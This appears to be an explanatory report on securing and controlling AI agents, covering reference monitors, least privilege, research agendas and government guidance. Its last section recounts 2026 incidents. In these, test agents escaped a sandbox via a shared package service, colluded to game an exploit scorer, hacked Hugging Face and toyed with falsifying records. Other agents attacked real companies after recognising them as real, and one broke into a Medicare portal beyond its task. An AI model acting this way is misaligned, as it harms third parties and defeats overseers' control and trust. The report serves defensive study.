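# Security and control of highly capable AI agents: why research lags and what has been proposed

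## What an AI agent consists of, and what security and control mean

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools and a memory, which carries out a task over many steps. Besides returning text, as a chatbot does, it can open files, send messages, run programs and spend money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent acts with little or no human oversight. This research agenda, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that the use of agents rose sharply during 2025 and that doubts about their reliability and security are a barrier to adoption.

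For more than fifty years, computer security researchers have studied how to stop people and programs that share a machine from reading or changing what belongs to one another. AI safety researchers study whether a trained model does what its makers and users intend, and how to limit the harm if it does not. Agents need both kinds of work because they have access to valuable things and their behaviour comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote line by line.

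### One payment from start to finish

Suppose a clerk asks an AI agent to pay this month's invoice from a parts supplier. The request goes first to the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. The scaffold combines the request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, including the required format for calling each one, and sends this text to the model. The model returns more text, in this case a request to open the mailbox.

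The model cannot open anything itself. The scaffold reads the request, logs in with a password it holds, fetches the supplier's email and adds the contents to the model's next input. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", says that the model proposes an action and the harness determines the conditions under which that action has external effects. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark while the agent built around it is unsafe, for instance because the scaffold grants credentials too broadly.

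The email contains an invoice for 4,800 euros. The model requests a search of the company's document store, and the search tool returns the contract passage that sets the price at 4,800 euros a month. The scaffold saves a note to memory that the two figures match. The model then asks for a question to be sent to another agent, run by the purchasing department, which replies that the parts have arrived. The model requests a draft in the payment system. The scaffold shows the draft to the clerk's manager, who approves it, and the bank makes the transfer.

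*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes the same process as a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates the stored state. The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses to go on. Some agents have a separate planner that breaks the task into steps beforehand. The agent's environment is everything outside the model and the scaffold that the agent can read or affect. A channel is any route between the agent and its environment, and the payment task uses six.

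| Channel | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk and manager | The task; approval or refusal | Questions; the draft for approval |
| Mailbox | The supplier's message and invoice | Replies and attachments |
| Document store | Passages of the contract | Search terms; new or changed files |
| Memory | Notes from earlier steps and tasks | New notes |
| Purchasing department's agent | News of the delivery | Questions, with any data they contain |
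| Payment system | Account details and confirmations | Drafts and payment orders |

All the incoming material reaches the model as text, whether it comes from the manager or from a stranger with the company's email address.

The action boundary is the set of interfaces through which the agent reads or changes protected resources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, lists file access, command execution, network communication and updates to stored state. In the payment task, the boundary lies between the model's request and the tool's execution of it. The agent crosses it when it reads the contract, pays the supplier or saves the note to memory, since the note can influence a later task. Comparing the two figures does not cross the boundary, because the model does this itself.

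### Security, control and alignment

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined security as the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer or the information in it. They divided violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of its use, where "unauthorized" means against the wishes of the person who controls the information. An agent in the accounts department could commit all three by sending the contract to a competitor, overwriting the supplier's bank details, and filling the payment queue with so many drafts that the clerk can no longer work. For agents, security means preventing forbidden actions and data flows, whether an attacker, an error or the model's own aims cause them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the same objective, and adds that a forbidden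 action the system blocks before execution does not count as a violation.

The term "control" comes from engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, and it keeps doing so when someone opens a window. Casper and Mindermann use the term in this sense, to mean that people or mechanisms monitor a running system and intervene where needed, often in a feedback loop, so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances and uncertainty. For the payment agent, observation means keeping a record of its drafts and messages, which a person or program compares with the contracts and the budget. Correction can mean pausing the agent, withdrawing its access to the payment system or asking the bank to reverse a transfer. These steps have to happen quickly enough to prevent harm. If the bank pays within seconds and a supervisor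 reads the record on Fridays, any correction comes after the money has gone, so control also includes constraints that people set in advance.

Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. Security and control, by contrast, describe the whole system around the model. Casper and Mindermann use "alignment" for the work of aligning a model, and warn that other authors define all these terms differently.

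Alignment can fail while security and control hold. Suppose training rewarded the model for closing invoices, and the supplier has billed 5,300 euros against a contract price of 4,800. The model requests the full 5,300 because that closes the case soonest. The payment system rejects any sum above the contract price, and a supervisor who sees the rejection pauses the agent.

Control can fail on its own because of an ordinary software design choice. Suppose the supplier withdraws the invoice and the clerk presses "stop", but the scaffold checks for a stop signal only at the end of a task. The agent keeps searching contracts and writing drafts for another hour, and nobody can halt it. It has permission for every step, and each step serves the clerk's original request.

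Security can also fail while control holds. Suppose the model tries to clear up a discrepancy by attaching the contract file to a reply. The file also contains a rival supplier's prices, which company rules forbid anyone to send out, but the mail tool doesn't check for them. A monitor flags the message within seconds, and staff withdraw the agent's access to mail before it sends another. The model was trying to do what the clerk wanted, and the feedback loop brought the system back within its limits, but the prices had already been disclosed. Security and control do overlap, and any excursion beyond the limits could also be called a failure of control. But a feedback loop exists to correct deviations, so it has to tolerate some of them, while a rule about confidential prices is broken the first time they are sent out.

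### Three causes of the same wrong transfer

Suppose the agent requests a transfer of 4,800 euros to an account that does not belong to the supplier. An outsider may have caused this by planting instructions in the email, a technique called prompt injection. The model may have mistakenly taken the account number from another firm with a similar name. Or the model may be pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. If training left it with a tendency to clear the queue by any means, it might pick an account despite evidence that it is the wrong one, because payments to that account go through without queries.

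*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, similarly sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user does. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and in a mistake it causes harm without knowing. The paper adds structural risks, which arise among many people, organizations or AI systems with no single one at fault. Prompt injection fits awkwardly into this scheme, since the clerk who uses the agent is innocent and a third party has the bad intent. The line between mistake and misalignment is also blurred, because it depends on what a model "knows", a word the paper stretches to cover even an instinctive bias left by training. An accountant looking at a wrong transfer could hardly tell whether a mistake or misalignment had caused it.

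The simplest form of limit at the action boundary is a reference monitor, which checks each requested action against a policy and permits or rejects it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), which credits the idea to a 1972 report by James Anderson, formalizes the steps. Let *s* be the current state of everything the policy cares about, and *t* the tool call that the agent requests. Before the call runs, the monitor computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*). It then applies the policy Π, which returns Allow or Block for *s′*. If the result is Block, the call never runs, the state stays at *s*, and the agent receives a message explaining the refusal.

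A policy might allow the supplier to receive at most 4,800 euros a month, and only on the account in the company's supplier register. If the company has already paid this month's invoice and the agent requests the same sum again, the projected total is 9,600 euros and the monitor blocks the call. The monitor also blocks any transfer to an unregistered account, whatever the amount. Neither Δ nor Π takes the agent's reason as an input, so the monitor refuses the same *t* whether it results from the planted email, the confusion of names or the unwanted aim.

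A monitor can use an agent's stated reason for an action without trusting it. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the agent declares which tool it will use, the intended effect and its evidence, and the monitor compares this declaration with the application's own records. For example, if the agent cites a contract as grounds for a payment, the monitor checks whether the contract covers it. This check doesn't reveal why the model chose the payment. The researchers evaluated the scheme on a policy profile they wrote themselves and left production conditions to future work, so the results support the design more than they show how well it would work in a real accounts department.

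A limit meant to hold whatever the cause of an agent's misbehavior must withstand the worst cause. Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that the designers of operating systems at the time had built controls with only accidents in mind, and that a hostile user who could write programs was able to get past them. Agents raise the same problem, because a confused model makes one wrong request, while a manipulated or misaligned one may keep trying until a request gets through. Shah and colleagues therefore plan for the AI system as an "untrusted insider", someone who already has access to the organization's systems.

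The monitor also checks only what the policy covers. An invoice for parts that never arrived satisfies both rules above if it shows the contract price and the registered account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges more generally that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended. The cause matters again once the monitor has blocked the transfer, because a planted email, a muddled register and a badly trained model require different fixes.

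### What the check depends on

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that treats agents as a kind of operating system, argues that the check has to sit outside the model, where the agent can neither alter it nor go around it. Adding a rule to the agent's standing instructions never to pay an account missing from the register can't replace the monitor. The model receives that rule in the same input as the supplier's email, so the email can override it, however carefully the developer words the rule or trains the model.

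The security guarantees also depend on a set of parts working correctly, called the trusted computing base. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a system, whether hardware, firmware or software. For the payment limit, it includes the monitor, the operating system beneath it and the supplier register, which is easy to overlook. If the agent has permission to edit the register, it can add a wrong account, and the monitor will then allow the transfer.

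Researchers disagree about whether the model belongs to this base. Dehghantanha includes its weights (the numbers set during training) and its standing instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* excludes the model and makes no assumptions about its behaviour. Dehghantanha partly shares this caution and wants operators to treat the model's output as code from an untrusted source. A company has to protect the weights from tampering, but leaving the model out of the base is safer. A guarantee that relies on the model behaving well is no stronger than the evidence that it will, and Casper and Mindermann find that current formal verification methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

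Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The payment agent needs to read one supplier's contract and write drafts, so its credentials should not give it access to other contracts or to the function that releases money. Saltzer and Schroeder valued the principle chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also limits what a hijacked agent can do.

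Complete mediation requires the monitor to check every protected action. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with one door and a guard at the door. If the payment agent can also run scripts, and a script can reach the bank directly, the wall has a second door that the monitor doesn't guard. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime. If the manager approves the draft at ten o'clock and the account number in it changes at eleven, the approval was for a different payment, so the monitor has to check the transfer again when the agent requests it.

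## Why capability, complexity and many channels together create a research gap

Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege and complete mediation in 1975. The argument that AI agents need new research beyond these principles has three premises. A more capable agent can do more damage when something goes wrong, and it can find weaknesses that a simpler program would never come across. The systems around the model are too complex for anyone to reliably predict what an agent will do. Every channel is another way for attackers to get in or for data to leak out. Ordinary software has these problems to some degree, but in agents each one makes the other two worse.

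### Capability

A program that can only fill in a payment form can at worst fill it in wrongly, but an agent that can also write and run scripts can do whatever those scripts have permission to do. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of security threats, stresses the ability to break a goal into steps, keep track of partial progress and change course when a step fails. Companies buy agents for this ability, but it also means that a capable agent may look for another way to reach its goal when an action is refused, where a weaker one would stop. If the mail tool rejects an attachment, the payment agent might upload the contract to a file-sharing site instead, with no attacker involved.

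*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with the human threats that companies already plan for. Like an employee, an agent inside a company holds internal credentials, but it can also act on a scale more typical of outside attackers. Security teams usually plan for many users with few permissions or a few trusted people with many permissions, and an agent fits neither pattern. However, an agent has no body, so it can't plug in a USB stick or follow someone through a locked door.

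A popular measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by the research organization METR. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the time horizon at an 80% success rate doubles about every 4.2 months.

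Casper and Mindermann report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They also report that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk, a category that includes automating an attack from start to finish. Neither finding translates directly into danger, because defenders can use the same models to find and patch vulnerabilities first, and because, as Casper and Mindermann note, agents consistently fail to do reliably in practice some of the tasks that benchmarks suggest they can do.

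### Complexity

An ordinary payment program handles the same invoice the same way every time, but an agent may not, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national agencies. An agent's actions can differ even when the prompts look identical, because the model's output is partly random and the other material in its input varies. Errors can also spread. If the agent wrongly notes in memory that a supplier has changed its name, every later task that reads the note starts from a false fact.

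Developers cannot rely on chatbot tests alone to predict how an agent built on the same model will behave. Casper and Mindermann cite experiments in which models complied with harmful requests more often as agents than as chatbots.

Responsibility for an agent's parts is also divided. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents from templates. OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer configures the agent and decides which actions need approval. Customers can't inspect the model, and they may use their agents in ways HubSpot didn't foresee.

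Engineers have long confined programs they did not fully understand. A reference monitor does not depend on a program's reasoning, so unpredictable reasoning alone doesn't defeat it. The hard part is writing the monitor's policy, because someone has to decide in advance which files, messages and payments a task will require. The less predictable the agent's route, the more tempting it is to grant broad permissions so that the agent never gets stuck.

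### Channels

Suppose the company extends the payment agent to take input from 12 sources and use 40 tools. Any source might influence any tool call, which gives 12 × 40 = 480 paths from a source to an action. One path runs from an emailed invoice to a bank transfer, and another from a job applicant's CV to an outgoing message. Each additional source adds 40 paths, and each additional tool adds 12. If the result of one call can also influence the next, there are 12 × 40 × 40 = 19,200 paths through two calls.

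Adding tools takes little effort. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products they examined supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools through it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that every component of an agentic system widens the area open to attack.

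The figure of 480 paths overstates the work of defence, however. Many paths are harmless, such as the one from the company calendar to a currency converter. A monitor that ignores where a request came from needs only one set of rules for each of the 40 tools. If the rules depend on origin, the system can attach one of 12 labels to incoming data, and each tool's rules can refer to those labels instead of requiring 480 separate policies. Testers save less work, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction in an email may still obey it in a calendar entry.

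### How the three compound

Let *p* be the chance that an agent makes a harmful mistake at any one step, and *n* the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of making no mistakes is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000. To keep the risk at 1% over 1,000 steps, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about 0.001%.

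The steps in a real task are not independent. If the agent misreads the word "net" on one invoice, it may misread it on every invoice that day. Even when the connection between failures is unknown, the average failure rate limits how many runs can contain a failure. That number is lowest when all the failures fall in the same few runs and highest when no two fall in the same run.

| Steps | All failures fall in the same runs | Steps independent | No two failures in the same run |
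|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 100% |

In the left-hand column, only one run in a thousand goes wrong, but every step in that run fails. A company might prefer a thousand separate errors to one agent that misdirects every payment in a batch. The failure rate can also change during a run. A false note in memory raises it for later steps, while an agent that rechecks its work can catch a mistake before it does harm.

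The calculation no longer holds when someone plants instructions, because an attacker looks for the weakest of the 480 paths rather than drawing steps at random, and can try again after each failed attempt. A low average failure rate then offers little protection, because security depends on the weakest path the attacker can find.

Expected harm is roughly the number of opportunities for failure, times the chance that each one leads to failure, times the damage when it does. More channels create more opportunities, and so do the longer tasks that more capable agents can do. Complexity keeps developers from knowing the chance of failure, let alone reducing it for every path. Greater capability also raises the possible damage. If the opportunities and the damage both double while the chance of failure stays the same, expected harm quadruples.

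But more capable models also make mistakes less often. A model could hardly complete 16-hour tasks half the time if it made errors as often as earlier models that could manage only a few minutes of work. Whether accidents do more harm overall therefore depends on whether error rates fall faster than task length and possible damage grow. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for handling money. If the chance of failure were the same for every minute of work, a model with that success rate on 16-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. And a model that gets better at honest tasks may not get equally better at resisting planted instructions, because attackers adapt those instructions to the model.

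### What developers disclose about safety

Outsiders have little information for estimating these failure rates. From 95 candidates, Staufer and colleagues chose 30 publicly available general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, product demonstrations and correspondence with the developers, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. Eight of the fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no information for 135 of those 240 entries.

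Enterprise agents, which businesses connect to their own records and workflows, had the largest gaps, at 66% of fields compared with 44% for chat products. Nine of the 30 products had published capability scores. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 products and no information about outside testing was available for 23. Only four had a safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than of the model inside it.

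The researchers found a documented sandbox or similar isolation for nine products, and a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20. Four others, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx, run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them.

An empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, and some of the 21 products without a documented sandbox may well have one. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents' behaviour, and when they asked the developers for corrections, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the survey's first edition, had already found ample information about capabilities and little about safety, but the selection criteria have changed since, so the two editions can't show a trend. The survey does establish that a buyer usually can't compare the safety of these products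 from public documents.

### What two research agendas put first

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, one of two efforts that year to decide which work matters most, updates the 2025 edition with proposals from other lists of priorities and from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by 29 governments. The draft went to a steering committee and to everyone attending a meeting in May 2026, and was then revised over several rounds of comments. The process aims for broad agreement and produces no numerical ranking. Contributors differ, according to the text, on how to order the objectives.

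It labels three priorities critical. One is preventing and withstanding the growing misuse of AI, especially for cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The third is better evaluation, alignment and control of systems that resist oversight, which is harder when models can tell they are being tested. It has a separate list for agents, which includes sandboxing, defences against prompt injection, real-time monitoring and a way to trace an action to the agent that took it. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege and human oversight.

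Gekker and colleagues scored possible research projects for cost-effectiveness. They invited 30 experts to scoping interviews, five of whom took part, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing projects on each topic. Each project's cost-effectiveness score was its average importance divided by the product of its average effort and one plus the number of existing projects.

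The table gives a selection of the results, using the scores from before the researchers merged overlapping topics.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Permission frameworks for agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Hardware protection for AI systems while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |
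| AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | 0.12 |
| Proofs that an AI system cannot take certain actions | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| Risk management framework for agents | 33.14 | 0.84 |
| Specifications for top-level simulated attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |

A change in one participant's rating could reorder the top five projects. Before averaging, the researchers converted a rating of 4 into 10 points and a rating of 5 into 100. If all 14 participants rated a project and one of them moved from 4 to 5, its average would rise by 6.4 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. It is safer to treat the top five, which include permission frameworks for agents, as a group.

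The cost-effectiveness formula is also biased, because it assumes that existing projects share the benefit equally. It therefore gives a problem a lower score when many teams are working on it, even if none of them has solved it. A low-scoring problem may still be hard, so a low score is no reason to expect a solution soon.

Some of the agenda's authors stand to gain from it. Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells simulated attacks, evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and hold equity in it, and its researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for agents. The paper discloses all this and acknowledges that its recommendations could expand the market for both companies' services. RAND, the research institute where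 several of the authors work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and had them check whether these interests had influenced the paper. The conflict matters most for the high ranking of simulated attacks and audits. It matters less for permission frameworks, which the Singapore group's emphasis on least privilege also supports.

### What six national agencies advise

The guidance comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, the structure of connected systems, and accountability.

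One of their scenarios closely resembles the payment task. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

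The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organizations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of handing it to an agent. On a strict reading, this advice would rule out an agent that reads confidential contracts and orders payments.

At the same time, the agencies tell organizations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a separate discipline. Most of the measures they recommend are familiar, such as giving each agent its own identity, separating networks, checking outside components and keeping logs that the agent can't alter. They also acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, relevant standards are immature, and rules made for people don't always work for agents. Their advice to keep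 agents to low-risk tasks suggests that they don't expect the familiar measures to be enough for riskier ones.

### Unsolved problems and known measures nobody applied

Some of these problems can be solved without new research. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the most prominent ones. They think market incentives were too weak to make companies act. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum survey in which only 37% of organizations said they had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deployment.

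The claim about preventable incidents covers more than agents, though. Casper and Mindermann also describe sexual deepfakes and harm to psychologically vulnerable users, and they call the science of preventing child abuse images comparatively mature. They are more guarded about agents, writing that some of the ten principles are well established and fairly easy to apply, but that systems of many agents and the supply chains behind them are still research topics. In 2026 agents also reached systems outside their tasks, and what would have stopped them has to be examined case by case.

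Some security faults come from failing to apply known measures, and engineers can fix them without new research. One example is a payment agent with no monitor to block transfers to unregistered accounts. Others are an email assistant that can write to every inbox in the company, which the agencies cite as a case of excessive permissions, and a system that checks permissions only at start-up.

The invoice for parts that never arrived is harder, because planted text could lead the agent to record the delivery as made, and the payment would then break no rule. The company could require a signed delivery note, as accountants have long done, but that helps only with this kind of payment. Nobody has a general method for making a model treat everything in an email as information and never as an instruction. The standard defence is to train models on examples of attacks. Casper and Mindermann describe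 this defence as flawed, although developers have made their safeguards much harder to break.

Limiting an agent's permissions is partly a matter of applying a known principle, least privilege, and partly an open research problem. Least privilege works only if someone knows what the task requires, and people use agents for tasks they can't specify step by step. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps stopping to ask, which gives its users a reason to widen them. A method for deriving narrow permissions from a loosely worded request would make least privilege easier to follow, so failure to apply a known measure is sometimes a sign of missing research.

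Some other measures require more than one company to act. Zhang and colleagues find that several promising safeguards, including emerging protections for the Model Context Protocol, depend on coordination between institutions, which current arrangements do not provide. A company can verify an outside agent's identity only if that agent's developer issues credentials in a form both sides accept.

The unsolved problems may also be serious even if the recorded incidents were preventable. As long as simple attacks succeed, attackers have little reason to attempt difficult ones, so the recorded failures are mostly simple. Better use of known measures would prevent those first and leave the harder cases. Nobody knows how many would remain, partly because companies publish so little about tests and failures. At Gekker and colleagues' workshop, threat intelligence sharing scored within a fraction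 of a point of first place for importance, and their final list combines it with incident reporting.

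## What happened in 2026 when agents reached systems outside their tasks

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested broke into computer systems unrelated to their tasks. They entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They also entered the systems of three organizations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has not named. In tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. All of this happened while developers and evaluators were running the agents with some of the usual safeguards missing, not in ordinary customer use.

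The failures were of three kinds. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment to reach Hugging Face. Anthropic believed its agents had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open. The agents in the Medicare case and at AISI were using the internet for their work, and used it in ways nobody had planned for.

### Isolation broken: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, and it described the tests and what went wrong in them in a technical report that August. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. It also left out the products' standing instructions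 and the second model that reviews risky tool calls. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers, and an internal-only research model trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. But the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that fetched software packages from outside. The agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities in this service and used it to reach the internet indirectly. One agent also gained control of the machine running its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls kept it offline until it used the shared service too. OpenAI had set up the service partly to reduce contact with the outside. The service was part of the trusted computing base because the isolation depended on it working correctly.

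Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined it, although agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

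Many of the tasks had no solution because the specified vulnerability could not be exploited. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, about 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions that Hugging Face might hold. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had included no such check. On both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score on their assigned test by forbidden means.

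Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, using login credentials that users had exposed online and weaknesses in the platform's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to one of the platform's computing clusters.

METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, supplied the data and could redact the text. The investigators delegated much of the reading of about 1,300 transcripts to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and some of those agents' errors went unnoticed for a while. Some of the agents under investigation had also experimented with falsifying records of their actions, though METR found only small trials. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

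In May, agents in training runs started leaving one another notes on the package service. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the service, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service, and responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI withdrew a credential that many research workloads shared, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through a different vulnerability.

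Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. An alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network led responders to a collection of Hugging Face credentials, and only then, on 20 July, did OpenAI connect the intrusion with its own agents. This was 23 days after the June alert. OpenAI stopped the evaluation the same day, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

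OpenAI has since limited outgoing traffic from its research systems to approved destinations and put two separate layers of network controls around high-risk work. It is also isolating or replacing the shared services. In training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, OpenAI now automatically monitors the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts). It aims to notify staff of anything worrying within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but METR's investigation did not cover that claim.

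Protecting against a breakout requires barriers that fail independently, so that one compromised service does not give the agent access to everything else. Every service the agent can reach has to be treated as part of the boundary. When OpenAI repaired only the weakness that agents had last used, the repair held them back for about a day. It is harder to say whether any set of barriers can contain a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities by itself.

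### Isolation misconfigured: Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which agents gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The agents had been told to break into machines on a simulated network and retrieve a flag. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular, whose founders contributed to the research agenda by Gekker and colleagues. The agents therefore did not have to escape the test environment, and they got into the real systems by basic means such as weak passwords.

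In four of the runs, agents using Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

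The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the system was real, and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it realized its target was real. Anthropic cautiously suggests that this fits a pattern of more advanced models responding better. But there were few runs and each model faced a different scenario, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from that of the situation.

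Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This fairly describes the runs in which the agent believed it was still inside the exercise, but it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well. In those runs, the agent never stopped on the grounds that the system was real, though in two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

To catch a faulty setting, someone has to try every route out of the environment before the run instead of trusting the specification. Anthropic lists this check and live monitoring of the logs among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It also thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such instructions take little effort and are worth adding, but they work only if the model follows them.

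### Permitted access used in an unplanned way

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was using the internet to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes these events, based on government documents released on 23 November. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no sign of access to patient records.

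Unlike the agents in the other cases, this one had no hacking task. The message exchange at OpenAI in May also began with ordinary work, when an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. Agents can therefore overstep their limits even when their task does not involve attacking anything.

OpenAI's security staff had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. The company notified the agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized and said that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner. The company now monitors training in real time, and it alerted the government of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

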